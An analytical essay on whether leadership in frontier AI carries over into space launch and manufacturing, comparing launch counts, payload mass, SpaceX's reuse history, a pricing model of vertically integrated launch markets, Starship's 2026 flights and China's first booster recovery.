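# Whether a lead in frontier AI becomes a lead in space industry and launch

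## Who leads in AI, launch and space manufacturing today, and how each lead is measured

Space launch means carrying satellites, people and cargo into orbit by rocket. Twelve countries have done this, and one American company, SpaceX, now carries most of what goes into orbit. Launch makes possible a wider space industry, which builds satellites, sells services from them and, so far only in trials, makes things in orbit. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, comes from a handful of companies, most of which do not launch rockets.

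If a company or a country pulls ahead in AI, does it thereby pull ahead in space? There are three candidate answers.

The first answer is that the leader in AI will also lead in space industry and launch. Rockets and factories are products of engineering, which is largely cognitive work, and the AI leader has the best AI to do that work. This argument gets stronger as AI advances. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Together with capable robots, it would make an industrial explosion possible, a period in which AI and robots build more robots and factories, so that physical output doubles ever faster. A modest lead at the start of that period could become an enormous one a few years later.

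On the second answer, the launch leader keeps its lead by buying the AI it needs. Anyone can rent a good AI model, and competing models tend to catch up with the best one, but an AI leader can't rent a decade of practice at landing boosters, an engine factory, or a coastal launch site with its permits.

The third answer is that the advantage lies with whoever controls energy and manufacturing. Rocket companies and AI companies both need electricity, metal, machine tools and chips. One of these may be scarce enough to limit both industries, however abundant the others become. Whoever controls that input would then have an advantage over the leaders in both AI and rockets.

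All three answers start from who holds what today, and that depends a good deal on how one counts.

### What it takes to reach orbit

An object in orbit is falling, but it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it drops. Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, between about 160 and 2,000 kilometers up, where this takes a speed of roughly 7.7 kilometers per second. Lifting one kilogram to 400 kilometers takes about 3.7 megajoules of energy, and giving it the speed to stay there takes about 29, eight times as much. A rocket that only reaches the edge of space and falls back can therefore be far smaller than one that reaches orbit.

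A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry that mass along until it throws it. The rocket equation gives the price:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

Here m₀ is the mass at liftoff, m₁ the mass once the propellant is gone, Δv the speed the rocket must gain and vₑ the speed of its exhaust. Reaching low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometers per second, which includes the speed lost to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Kerosene engines have an exhaust speed of about 3.3 kilometers per second. At these values m₀/m₁ is a little above 17, so propellant makes up about 94% of the liftoff mass, and the engines, tanks and payload make up the other 6%.

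Engineers ease the problem by building rockets in stages and dropping each stage when its tanks are empty. Even so, the payload is a small fraction of the launch weight. SpaceX's main rocket, the Falcon 9, weighs about 550 metric tons on the pad. It can lift about 23 metric tons to low orbit if no part of the rocket is recovered, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before going public. A reusable rocket, which has at least one stage that returns and flies again, lifts less because it must save propellant for the landing.

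The 23 tons are payload, meaning the satellites, cargo or passengers that reach orbit. Mass to orbit, also called upmass, is the total payload delivered over a period. Launch capacity is the mass an actor could put up in a year with its rockets, pads, factories and permits. Nobody observes capacity directly, so mass to orbit is the usual substitute. It is lower than capacity whenever rockets fly half full or stand idle because they have nothing to carry. Cost per kilogram can mean either the cost or the price of putting one kilogram into low orbit, and cost and price can differ widely.

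### Launches and mass

The simplest way to measure the lead in launch is to count launches. *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, by the American analytics firm BryceTech, lists 325 orbital launches in 2025. American companies made 193 of them, Chinese organizations 93 and Russia 17, and no other country reached ten. SpaceX alone made 165, more than all countries outside the United States combined.

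SpaceX's lead is wider when measured by what the rockets carried. It launched 85% of the year's 4,544 spacecraft and about 2,225 of the 2,712 metric tons, or 82% of the mass. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) was second by mass, with about 262 tons.

BryceTech has also published editions for the first two quarters of 2026, *Global Orbital Space Launches Q1 2026* (2026) and *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026).

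| Period | Launches worldwide | United States | China | Mass to orbit (metric tons) | SpaceX's share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 325 | 193 | 93 | 2,712 | 82% |
| First quarter 2026 | 72 | 47 | 18 | 647 | 86% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 81 | 47 | 26 | 733 | 67% |

SpaceX's share fell from 86% to 67% partly because it carried less (491 tons, down from 556), but mostly because everyone else carried more. Its share for the half year was 76%, below the 80% that SpaceX says it has exceeded every year since 2023. One quarter is thin evidence of a trend, though. In *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026), the note that accompanies the second-quarter figures, BryceTech warns that quarterly totals now follow the deployment schedules of a handful of commercial constellations (fleets of satellites that work together). A slow quarter for one large operator therefore lowers the world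 total.

Other careful sources give quite different totals. Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026) reports the annual analysis by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a public catalogue of everything in orbit. His analysis gives 2,921 tons for the United States in 2025, 338 for China and 67 for Russia. The American figure alone is larger than BryceTech's figure for the world. McDowell's own running tables, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, give 3,194 tons for the world and 2,712 for the United States, which matches BryceTech's world figure only by coincidence. SpaceX reports roughly 2,213 metric tons in its prospectus, within 1% of BryceTech's estimate for the company.

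The figures from BryceTech and the Aviation Week article differ partly because BryceTech credits a payload to the company that launched it, while the article sorts payloads by the country that owns them. BryceTech also estimates the mass of satellites whose owners keep it secret, and analysts can arrive at different estimates.

The largest difference may be in what counts as payload. McDowell's tonnage includes the Space Shuttle orbiters, which were vehicles, not cargo. His launch count for 2025 also includes three near-orbital tests of Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket. If his tonnage counts Starship upper stages as it counts Shuttles, the three would add a few hundred tons and account for much of the gap with BryceTech. The published tables do not list them separately, so this is a guess. It is also unclear why McDowell's figure is 2,921 tons in Aviation Week but 2,712 in his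 own tables; he may have revised it.

A share needs a numerator and a denominator from the same source. SpaceX's 2,213 tons are 82% of BryceTech's world total but 69% of McDowell's.

Launch counts have the same problem on a smaller scale. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, which also uses McDowell's data, lists 181 attempts for the United States, while BryceTech lists 193. The difference is mostly due to Rocket Lab, which is headquartered in the United States and has a launch site in New Zealand. BryceTech and Aviation Week both count Rocket Lab's flights as American. Aviation Week's numbers add up to 198 American launches: 165 Falcon 9s, the three Starship tests and 30 by other companies. The 17-flight difference between Aviation Week's total and Payload's is very probably the launches from New Zealand.

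These disagreements don't change the order of the countries. It matters far more whether we count launches or payload mass. In McDowell's count for 2025, China made 92 of the world's 329 launch attempts, or 28%, but its 338 tons of payload were between 10% and 11% of the world total. The United States led China by about two to one in launches and by eight to one or a little more in mass. The average Chinese launch carried 3.7 tons, and the average Falcon 9 launch carried about 13.5.

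In 2026 the American lead over China has shrunk in number of launches but not in mass. The United States had made 121 of the year's 226 launch attempts by 28 September, according to the launch tables on Jonathan's Space Pages. China made 70 launches in the first nine months, up 19% on the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026). (The article calls these commercial launches, but BryceTech counted 44 Chinese launches of every kind by the end of June, so 70 must be close to the national total.) The American lead is now about 1.7 to one in launches and still more than eight to one in mass, at 1,811 tons against 214.5.

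Mass to orbit is a better guide to most consequences of a lead in space than the number of launches, because putting a factory, a data center or ten thousand satellites into orbit means lifting many tons. But it counts a kilogram delivered to 500 kilometers, where many of SpaceX's satellites fly, the same as a kilogram delivered to geostationary orbit at 36,000 kilometers, which takes a much bigger rocket. It also doesn't show how much a lead depends on a single rocket design. Aviation Week reported that in 2025 Chinese organizations flew 25 types of orbital rocket and American companies flew eight. By BryceTech's count, one of those eight, the Falcon 9, carried four fifths of the world's payload. A fault that grounded it would have temporarily removed most of the American lead.

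Launch counts will become an even poorer guide as Starship takes over, because SpaceX designed the current version to lift 100 tons, as much as seven average Falcon 9 flights carried in 2025. Starship made its first orbital flight on 28 September 2026 and put working satellites into orbit (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026), 26 in all (TechSpot, *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space*, 2026). A flight in mid-November carried 26 more, of a new and more capable generation (Quadratín Edomex, *Despliega Starship 26 satélites Starlink V3 en exitosa órbita terrestre*, 2026).

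*A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026) reports that November 2026 was the first month in four years without a Falcon 9 launch for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Counting only Falcon launches would suggest that Starlink launches had collapsed. The actual decline was probably smaller because one Starship carried 26 satellites, but that did not make up for the loss of about ten Falcon flights a month.

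### Launches for sale and launches for oneself

Most of SpaceX's launches have no outside customer. Of its 78 launches in the first half of 2026, 17 carried customers' payloads and 61 carried its own, nearly all of them Starlink satellites. SpaceX's own payloads made up an even larger share by mass, at 908 metric tons compared with 132 for customers.

Without SpaceX's own satellites, BryceTech's world total for the half year falls to about 470 tons. SpaceX carried about 28% of that, compared with four fifths of the total when its own satellites are included.

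OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) values the global launch market at 12 to 16 billion dollars in 2025 and describes large parts of it as captive, because governments often require national satellites to fly on national rockets. A cheaper or better rocket could therefore win a good deal less of the world's launch demand from its rivals than the total tonnage suggests.

Starlink launches demonstrate SpaceX's launch capacity, though they somewhat overstate its lead in the launch market because the company is its own customer. The rockets, pads and crews that lifted 908 tons of Starlink satellites could carry other payloads instead. SpaceX is also vertically integrated, meaning it owns the successive steps from the rocket through the satellite to the internet subscription. Unlike a competitor that buys launches, it can therefore decide by itself what the next thousand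 tons will be.

In the first half of 2026, launch was abundant overall but scarce for many outside customers, according to PitchBook's *2026 Vertical Snapshot* (2026), a survey of space companies by an investment data firm.

Launch revenue is a poor measure of who could put the most into orbit, because SpaceX is the largest user of its own rockets and its own payloads do not count as launch sales. In 2025, SpaceX's Space segment, which includes launches for customers and its crew and cargo spacecraft, brought in $4.1 billion, while the segment built around Starlink brought in $11.4 billion.

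### Who builds satellites, and who builds anything in space

SpaceX also builds more satellites than anyone else. Factory output is harder to observe than launches, but launches give a fair estimate of it over a period long enough for changes in stockpiles to average out. Two typical Starlink flights in the summer of 2026 carried 24 satellites (Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch 24 Starlink satellites on Falcon 9 rocket from Vandenberg* (2026)) and 27 (*SpaceX sends 27 Starlink satellites to orbit on 100th Falcon rocket launch*). At that rate, the 61 flights SpaceX made for itself in the first half of the year would have carried about 1,450 to 1,650 satellites, or eight to nine a day. Each weighs about 600 kilograms.

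All Chinese owners together put 345 payloads into orbit between January and 28 September 2026, according to Jonathan's Space Pages. That is a little over one a day, up from one a day in 2025. SpaceX alone put up about seven times as many. Its lead in mass is similar, as one would expect when most of the mass consists of satellites.

Satellites already in orbit are similarly concentrated. Aviation Week counted 14,300 active payloads at the end of 2025, of which 9,399, or about two thirds, were working Starlink satellites. The OECD puts Starlink's share at around 60%. American organizations of all kinds operated 76% of active satellites.

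Satellite counts have the same weakness as launch counts. SpaceX designed its new V3 satellite to send down one terabit of data per second, far more than the older models, so the number of satellites could fall over the next year or two while their capability rises. Mass is the steadier measure here too.

There is hardly any manufacturing in orbit to measure. Near-weightlessness allows some processes, such as making very pure materials, that gravity spoils on the ground. But BryceTech's breakdown of spacecraft by purpose for the second quarter of 2026 has no category for manufacturing. Communications accounts for 86% of the spacecraft and Earth observation for 8%. Any manufacturing spacecraft must be among the 3% for technology development or the 2% for everything else, and most of those surely have other purposes.

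Space manufacturing is still at the trial stage. Spaceflight Now reported that a test bed for making semiconductors launched on a Falcon 9 in early July 2026, alongside a batch of Starlink satellites. No company or country has a measurable lead in this field, and the firms that might one day lead it depend on others for launch.

### Who leads in AI

AI capability has no standard unit comparable to the kilogram for launch mass, so an AI lead is most usefully stated as the number of months a rival needs to match what the leader's systems can do now. The evidence comes from many kinds of tests, and the order near the top depends on the test used. Companies also have stronger models than those they have released, so a ranking of public models is somewhat out of date.

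In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. It is hard to say how far apart they are. The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring useful work. It gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Fable 5.2's score is about twice as high, but the comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and a single release can close a gap that large.

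Chinese developers are some months behind. Their best models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index at the start of December. A lead of some months is short compared with the time it takes to develop a rocket. A launch company anywhere can also download AI that is close to the best instead of building its own.

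SpaceX has its own AI model, Grok, which it acquired with the AI company xAI in February 2026. The prospectus describes Grok as "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" and cites its scores on a test of scientific reasoning. But in November Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*). By that forecast, SpaceX was at least two or three months behind a model that Anthropic had just surpassed with Fable 5.2.

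SpaceX's position in AI looks stronger when measured by revenue. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company took in 14.6 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, and that its AI business earned more than Starlink for the first time. SpaceX is therefore a large AI company by sales, though that does not make Grok a leading model.

The United States therefore ranks first in both fields and China second, but the leading companies in each field are mostly different. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launch no rockets and would have to buy launches, quite possibly from SpaceX, which competes with all three in AI. Similarly, in China, Moonshot and its rivals build AI models, while state-owned CASC launches most of the country's payload.

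## How SpaceX gained its launch lead and how fast China is catching up

SpaceX built its lead in launch without frontier AI. It first landed a booster, the lower stage of a Falcon 9, in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out. The landings depend on software that works out a path to the pad while the booster is falling. Lars Blackmore, who led that work at SpaceX, used a fast form of conventional mathematical optimization, not a trained model. AI tools have presumably helped the company's engineers since then, but too late to explain much of the lead.

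A feedback loop better explains SpaceX's launch lead. Recovering boosters makes flights cheaper, which lets SpaceX fly more often, and frequent flights help it improve the rocket. These flights need payloads, and Starlink has supplied most of them since 2019.

### Reuse, flight rate and Starlink

SpaceX recovers the Falcon 9's booster and nose cone but builds a new upper stage for every flight. Some boosters have flown more than 30 times. If the average is 20, 165 launches a year use up about eight boosters instead of 165. Having to build fewer boosters probably did more for SpaceX's flight rate than the money saved. Reuse saves less money than it seems to, because the company still pays for 165 upper stages, inspections and the ships that boosters land on, and landing the booster cuts the payload from about 23 tons to about 17.5.

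SpaceX learned to land boosters by practicing on customers' flights, starting in 2013. It attempted each landing after the booster had finished its work for the customer, so a crash did not affect the customer's mission. Frequent flights also gave engineers many chances to change the design. The first Falcon 9 could lift about 10 tons to low orbit, less than half of what the current version can lift.

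Then the company ran short of payloads. It had worked through a backlog of customers' satellites, and its launches fell from 21 in 2018 to 13 in 2019. Starlink launches began in May 2019, and the annual total rose to 26 in 2020, 61 in 2022 and 165 in 2025. About 122 of the 2025 launches carried Starlink satellites, which leaves about 43 for everyone else. SpaceX's launches grew about eightfold from 2018 to 2025, but would have only roughly doubled without Starlink.

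The same problem led ArianeGroup, Europe's main rocket builder, to argue against reusable rockets. In a 2018 interview with *Der Spiegel*, Alain Charmeau, then its head, supposed that Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year. With a rocket that could fly ten times, he said, the company would build one rocket a year and have no work for its factory. His objection was reasonable for a firm with few launches to sell, but SpaceX avoided the problem by becoming its own largest customer.

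SpaceX's launch lead began with government money. From 2006 onwards, NASA paid the company $396 million to help develop the Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station. The military later became a large customer too, and in April 2025 the US Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 missions worth about $5.9 billion. These contracts paid for a rocket that SpaceX could also sell to others and use itself.

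### What a kilogram costs and what SpaceX charges for it

SpaceX's prospectus gives a historical average launch cost of about $18,500 per kilogram to low orbit, compared with about $2,700 on the Falcon 9. One of its sources, the 2018 NASA paper *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, explains how such figures are calculated. The $18,500 is an average over launches between 1970 and 2000. The Falcon 9 figure is the advertised price at the time, $62 million, divided by a payload of 22,800 kilograms.

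The often-quoted figure of $2,700 per kilogram is based on SpaceX's price, not its costs. Most customers pay more per kilogram, because the figure divides $62 million, the price of a flight on which SpaceX kept the booster, by 22,800 kilograms, which a Falcon 9 can lift only when the booster is discarded. Dividing the same price by 13.5 tons, the average load in 2025, gives about $4,600 per kilogram.

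Christopher Couluris, then a director at SpaceX, said in 2020 that launching a reused Falcon 9 cost the company $28 million in total, less than half the advertised price. With a 13.5-ton payload, that is about $2,100 per kilogram. A company that buys Falcon 9 flights for a rival constellation therefore pays about twice what SpaceX pays to launch Starlink.

### Why a cheaper rocket has not made launches cheaper

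Rao (2026), in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, asks why the price of a Falcon 9 launch has barely fallen. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product often falls by a steady percentage each time total output doubles. At NASA's default rate of 15% per doubling, the growing number of Falcon 9 flights implies that the real cost per launch fell by roughly 70% between 2012 and 2026. The advertised price was $54 million in 2012 and fell by less than 6% after inflation over the same period. If SpaceX had kept its percentage margin constant, that fall in cost would have brought the price down to about $16 million in 2012 dollars.

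The 70% is a prediction from a general rule, and nobody outside SpaceX has measured the real figure, but Couluris's $28 million suggests the cost fell a long way.

Rao explains the gap with a model of two launch companies and two satellite constellations. Launcher S (SpaceX) can make at most k launches. Launcher B has no such limit, but its launches cost at least as much as S's. Each satellite needs one launch. Other customers want a − bp launches at price p, and the price of satellite service falls by γ with each satellite either constellation adds. The launchers compete by setting prices, and the constellations compete by choosing how many satellites to fly.

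Suppose S owns one of the constellations. It divides its k launches between its own satellites and m sales to outsiders. Every launch it sells is a satellite of its own that it doesn't fly, so it sells only up to the point where both uses earn the same:

profit from one more satellite of its own, before launch cost = p − m / (2b)

The term m / (2b) appears because selling one more launch lowers the price by 1 / (2b) on all m launches that S sells. S's cost per launch has dropped out because S makes k launches however it divides them, so its total launch cost doesn't change.

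Launcher B serves whatever demand S leaves over, and charges what a monopolist would:

p = (a + M − m + bL) / (2b)

M is the number of satellites in the independent constellation, and L is B's cost per launch. S's cost does not appear in this equation either, so if S finds a way to launch more cheaply, the market price stays the same and S keeps the whole saving. That saving is a rent, which is extra income from owning something in short supply, in this case launch capacity.

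Rao illustrates the model with k = 12, a = 11, b = 1, γ = 0.1 and L = 2, in arbitrary units. Solving the equations at those values, and again with S's capacity doubled, gives this:

| | No common ownership | S owns a constellation | S owns a constellation, capacity doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price | 4.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Satellites in constellation S | 3.9 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| Satellites in the independent constellation | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
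| Launches S sells to others | 12 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Common ownership raises the launch price by more than a third and nearly eliminates the independent constellation. Halving S's launch cost would change nothing in the table. Doubling S's capacity lowers the price, but S keeps ten of the twelve extra launches for itself. Cutting the cost of its rival, B, from 2 to 1 lowers the price by only about 0.2.

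The higher price gives new launch companies more reason to enter the market, since they can sell their limited capacity at that price. But a new constellation has to pay it and also compete with a larger incumbent. Rao suggests that the high price could attract a series of launch startups that never find enough customers to grow. Better AI could also make SpaceX's rockets cheaper to build without lowering the launch price for an AI company that wants satellites but has no rockets.

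This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that S uses all its launch capacity and wants more. If Starship makes launches plentiful, S could sell a launch without giving up one it would have used itself. It could then take the whole market by charging slightly less than B's cost. Even then, the price would fall only to about the cost of the next-best rocket, not to Starship's cost.

The model also covers only a single period, so S's lead cannot grow or shrink over time. It treats all launches as alike, though not every rocket can carry a satellite to a high orbit. Rao also assumes that S's launches go first to the customers who value them most. Who gets them first affects the size of the price increase, and possibly whether the price rises or falls.

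The flat price could also simply reflect market power, since a company with no close competitor can charge just under the next-best offer whether or not its capacity is scarce. The data so far fit both explanations, but the next two years may show which is better. SpaceX flew no Starlink missions on the Falcon 9 in November 2026. If Starlink moves to Starship for good and Falcon flights become plentiful, Rao's model implies that their price should fall. If it doesn't, market power is the better explanation.

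### Starship so far

The Falcon 9 loop is limited because every flight needs a new upper stage. With Starship, SpaceX is trying to reuse the upper stage as well.

Reusing an upper stage is much harder than reusing a booster. Starship's booster, Super Heavy, separates from the upper stage, Ship, at about a fifth of orbital speed. Ship returns at full orbital speed, so it has to shed about 25 times as much energy per kilogram. It also has to carry its heat shield and landing propellant to orbit, and each kilogram of them reduces the payload by a kilogram.

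Starship's 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, was its first orbital flight. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of Ship's six shut down early, Boyle reports. Ship completed nearly two orbits and released its satellites before SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). The booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

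On Starship's second orbital flight, launched on 13 November, SpaceX wanted to catch both stages with the mechanical arms on its launch tower in Texas. It caught only the upper stage, Ship, which circled the Earth 14 times and returned to the tower 22.5 hours after launch. This was the first catch of a stage returning from orbit (Boyle (2026), *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*).

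The booster had already diverted to the sea. Boyle says its onboard system detected a fuel-system alarm. *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) says the engines stopped too soon and the guidance system calculated that the booster was out of position. Both accounts may be true, and SpaceX was still investigating in mid-November.

The flight also suggests how much capacity Starship could add to Starlink. Its 26 satellites added as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the older satellite model, according to Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. By that measure, one Starship flight replaced roughly the ten Falcon flights that Starlink went without in November, though it carried far fewer satellites.

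SpaceX has caught three Starship boosters, all from the rocket's first version, and flown two of them again. It now flies the third version, which it had scheduled to debut in May 2026 (Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX targets May 19 for debut of Starship Version 3* (2026)). It has not yet recovered a third-version booster, and it has never reflown a Ship, Starship's upper stage.

SpaceX also hasn't shown that it can turn either stage around quickly, as Wall (2026) points out in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* The two reused boosters flew again after about four months and seven months, while the record for a Falcon 9 booster is nine days. Much depends on the heat shield of the Ship that came back in November. If engineers have to replace many of its tiles after each flight, Starship will be recoverable but not cheap. The Space Shuttle had that problem.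 NASA reused its orbiters many times, but a launch still cost about $1.5 billion. Greenwood adds that Moon missions will also need refueling in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet mastered.

### Forecasts of a near-monopoly

Musk predicted in a post that SpaceX would probably carry over 95% of the world's payload mass once Starship flew often with real payloads, which he expected in 2026, and perhaps 98% in 2027 (Tesla North's *SpaceX to Deliver 95% of Earth's Payload by 2026*, 2025). He later raised the figure to about 99% for a Starship that flies several times a day, "even if the others triple their current launch rate" (Geekspin's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will carry 99% of Earth's cargo to space*). In the November episode of the podcast from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global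 launch capacity once Starship is flying (listed in Forethought's *ForeWord*, 2026).

By BryceTech's count, everyone except SpaceX launched about 333 tons in the first half of 2026, a rate of roughly 670 tons a year. The figures below show what these shares require if each Starship carries the planned 100 tons, leaving out the Falcon 9.

| SpaceX's share of world mass | Tons SpaceX must lift per year | Starship flights per year |
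|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12,700 | about 130 |
| 98% | 33,000 | about 330 |
| 99% | 66,000 | about 660 |
| 99%, with rivals lifting three times as much | 199,000 | about 2,000 |

Two thousand flights a year is between five and six a day, so Musk's "several times a day" is consistent with the 99%. A 99% American share would take fewer Starship flights, because mass launched by other American companies counts towards it. By McDowell's figures, countries other than the United States launched about 480 tons in 2025, and outweighing them 99 to one would take about 480 Starship flights a year.

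The arithmetic is sound, but the flight rate is doubtful. Musk expects daily flights in 2027, according to Aviation Week's *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027* (2026), and 10,000 a year by 2030, according to Wall. Starship made four flights in the first eleven months of 2026, two of them orbital. The 95% forecast for 2026 depended on a condition that wasn't met, and SpaceX's share in the first half of the year was 76%.

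A more cautious guess is that Starship doubles its flights every year, as the Falcon 9 roughly did in its best years, such as 2022, when its launches rose from 31 to 61. That would mean 64 flights and 6,400 tons in 2030, less than a hundredth of Musk's targets but more than twice what the whole world launched in 2025. SpaceX's share of the world's payload, again without counting the Falcon 9, would be about 90% if its rivals' tonnage stayed the same and about 76% if it tripled.

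Launching that much mass also requires demand for it. No outside customer has 66,000 tons of satellites waiting, so forecasting a 99% share means forecasting that SpaceX will build and launch enormous constellations of its own. According to Wall, SpaceX plans 100,000 new Starlink satellites and a million satellites for AI computing. Forethought's figure doesn't depend on demand because it refers to capacity, which a country can have without using.

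### China's first recovered booster

On 10 July 2026 China recovered a booster for the first time. On its first flight, a Long March 10B took off from the commercial launch site on the island of Hainan and put a satellite into orbit. About six minutes after the two stages separated, a net on a floating platform more than 300 kilometers away caught the first stage as it came down upright (Global Times' *China enters rocket recovery era* (2026)). Catching the stage in a net saves the weight of landing legs, much as Starship's tower does.

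The rocket discards its second stage, so it is in the same class as the Falcon 9, not Starship. *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B* (Williams, 2026) reports that the rocket was built by an academy of the state-owned CASC, which announced this commercial version only in December 2025. *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (Wall, 2026) reports a plan to fly the recovered booster again by the end of 2026.

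Earlier Chinese attempts had failed. LandSpace, a private company in Beijing, launched its reusable Zhuque-3 in December 2025 and reached orbit, but the booster burned and crashed near its landing site. Later that month another CASC rocket, the Long March 12A, also reached orbit and lost its booster. In June 2024 a stage of the Tianlong-3, from the private company Space Pioneer, broke loose during a ground test, flew off and crashed into a hillside. State and private builders are trying several designs at once, and a state builder was the first to succeed.

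How far behind does this leave China? It depends on the milestone.

| Milestone | SpaceX | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First booster recovered from an orbital launch | December 2015 | July 2026 | 10.5 years |
| First booster flown again | March 2017 | Planned for the end of 2026 | Nearly 10 years at best |
| More than 90 launches in a year | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years |
| About 340 tons to orbit in a year | Around 2020 | 2025 | About 5 years |

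The last row is a rough estimate. China launched 338 tons in 2025, as much as 25 average Falcon 9 flights carried that year. That is close to the 26 launches SpaceX made in 2020.

The two-year gap in launches is the least informative. China reached 93 launches by building 93 rockets and throwing them away, which is an impressive feat of manufacturing but puts much less into orbit. Recovery and reflight are better indicators of where China will be in a few years, and there it trails by about a decade. Blue Origin, the second American company to land an orbital booster, also took a decade to match SpaceX, although it had the billionaire Jeff Bezos's backing and could hire from the same pool of engineers. Its first landing was in November 2025, only eight months before China's. Nobody managed to copy the Falcon 9 landings during those ten years, even though anyone could watch them live on the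 internet.

Knowing that a booster can land, and roughly how, gives a company only a small part of what it needs to land its own. Rocket technology therefore spreads far more slowly than AI, where Chinese developers trail by months.

China may close the rest of the gap faster than SpaceX opened it. SpaceX took 20 Falcon 9 flights to achieve its first landing and Blue Origin took two flights of its rocket, but the Long March 10B landed on its first. In *China’s long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, Billings (2026) sees this as a sign that China can surpass its Western competitors in at least one respect. If CASC keeps to its plan, it will also go from first recovery to first reflight in under six months, compared with 15 months for SpaceX.

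China also has plenty to launch. Guowang, a state-run internet constellation, is planned to have about 13,000 satellites, and Qianfan, which the city of Shanghai backs, about 15,000. All Chinese owners together launched 345 payloads in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, launching the two constellations would take about 60 years. SpaceX developed a reusable rocket and then had to create demand for it. In China the demand came first, and the state supports both the constellations and the rocket builders, so a builder there is less likely to end up with the idle factory that Charmeau feared.

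China's use of many different rockets may slow its progress. A company learns mostly from repeated flights of the same rocket, and Chinese organizations spread their 2025 launches over 25 types, an average of fewer than four flights each, while SpaceX flew one type 165 times. Unless the government or the market narrows the field to one or two reusable designs that fly constantly, China could have more launches than SpaceX had at the same stage and still learn less.

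SpaceX took about eight years from its first landing to reach nearly 100 launches a year, and ten to reach 165. If China repeated that history starting in July 2026, it would match today's Falcon 9 in about 2036. With more demand and a working example to follow, it could plausibly do so in five to seven years, between 2031 and 2033. But it would still trail SpaceX, which will have moved beyond the Falcon 9 by then if Starship works. China's closest counterpart to Starship, the Long March 9, is not due to fly until the 2030s.

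### Other challengers

The Aerospace Corporation (2026), a nonprofit that advises the US government, judges that only SpaceX and Blue Origin are putting large amounts of private money into the heaviest class of rockets. Blue Origin's New Glenn lifts about 45 tons and reuses its first stage, but it has struggled to fly regularly. In June 2026 the company was promising to resume flights by the end of the year, Spaceflight Now reported. The same week, NASA's head urged the company to find another launcher for its Moon landers.

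Vulcan, which belongs to Boeing and Lockheed Martin's joint venture United Launch Alliance, and Europe's Ariane 6 are both single-use rockets. Vulcan had a failure in November 2026. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, and Europe made fewer than ten launches in 2025.

Amazon, which has no rockets of its own, ordered up to 83 launches in 2022 for its internet constellation, now called Leo, on Vulcan, Ariane 6 and New Glenn. All three rockets ran late, and at the end of 2023 Amazon bought three Falcon 9 flights from SpaceX, its main competitor in satellite internet. Amazon's position closely matches that of the independent constellation in Rao's model.

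Governments keep these challengers in business partly to preserve alternatives to SpaceX. Of the 54 missions that the US Space Force assigned in April 2025, 26 went to United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin, at higher average prices than SpaceX's. But 26 missions spread over several years are too few to start the kind of feedback loop that 122 Starlink launches a year started for SpaceX.

### Whether earlier leaders kept their position

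The Soviet Union did not keep its launch lead. At its peak in the 1970s and 1980s, it launched about 100 rockets a year, more than the rest of the world combined. That count overstated its lead, because many Soviet satellites worked for only weeks and needed constant replacement. The budget for those satellites collapsed with the Soviet state, and Russia made only 17 launches in 2025.

The United States lost the commercial market in a different way. In the early 1980s its government tried to put nearly all American payloads on the Space Shuttle and let production of other rockets decline. After the Challenger accident in January 1986, the Shuttle did not fly for more than two and a half years, and the government permanently stopped using it for most commercial satellites. Europe's Ariane rockets picked up the business and launched around half of the world's commercial satellites for much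 of the next two decades.

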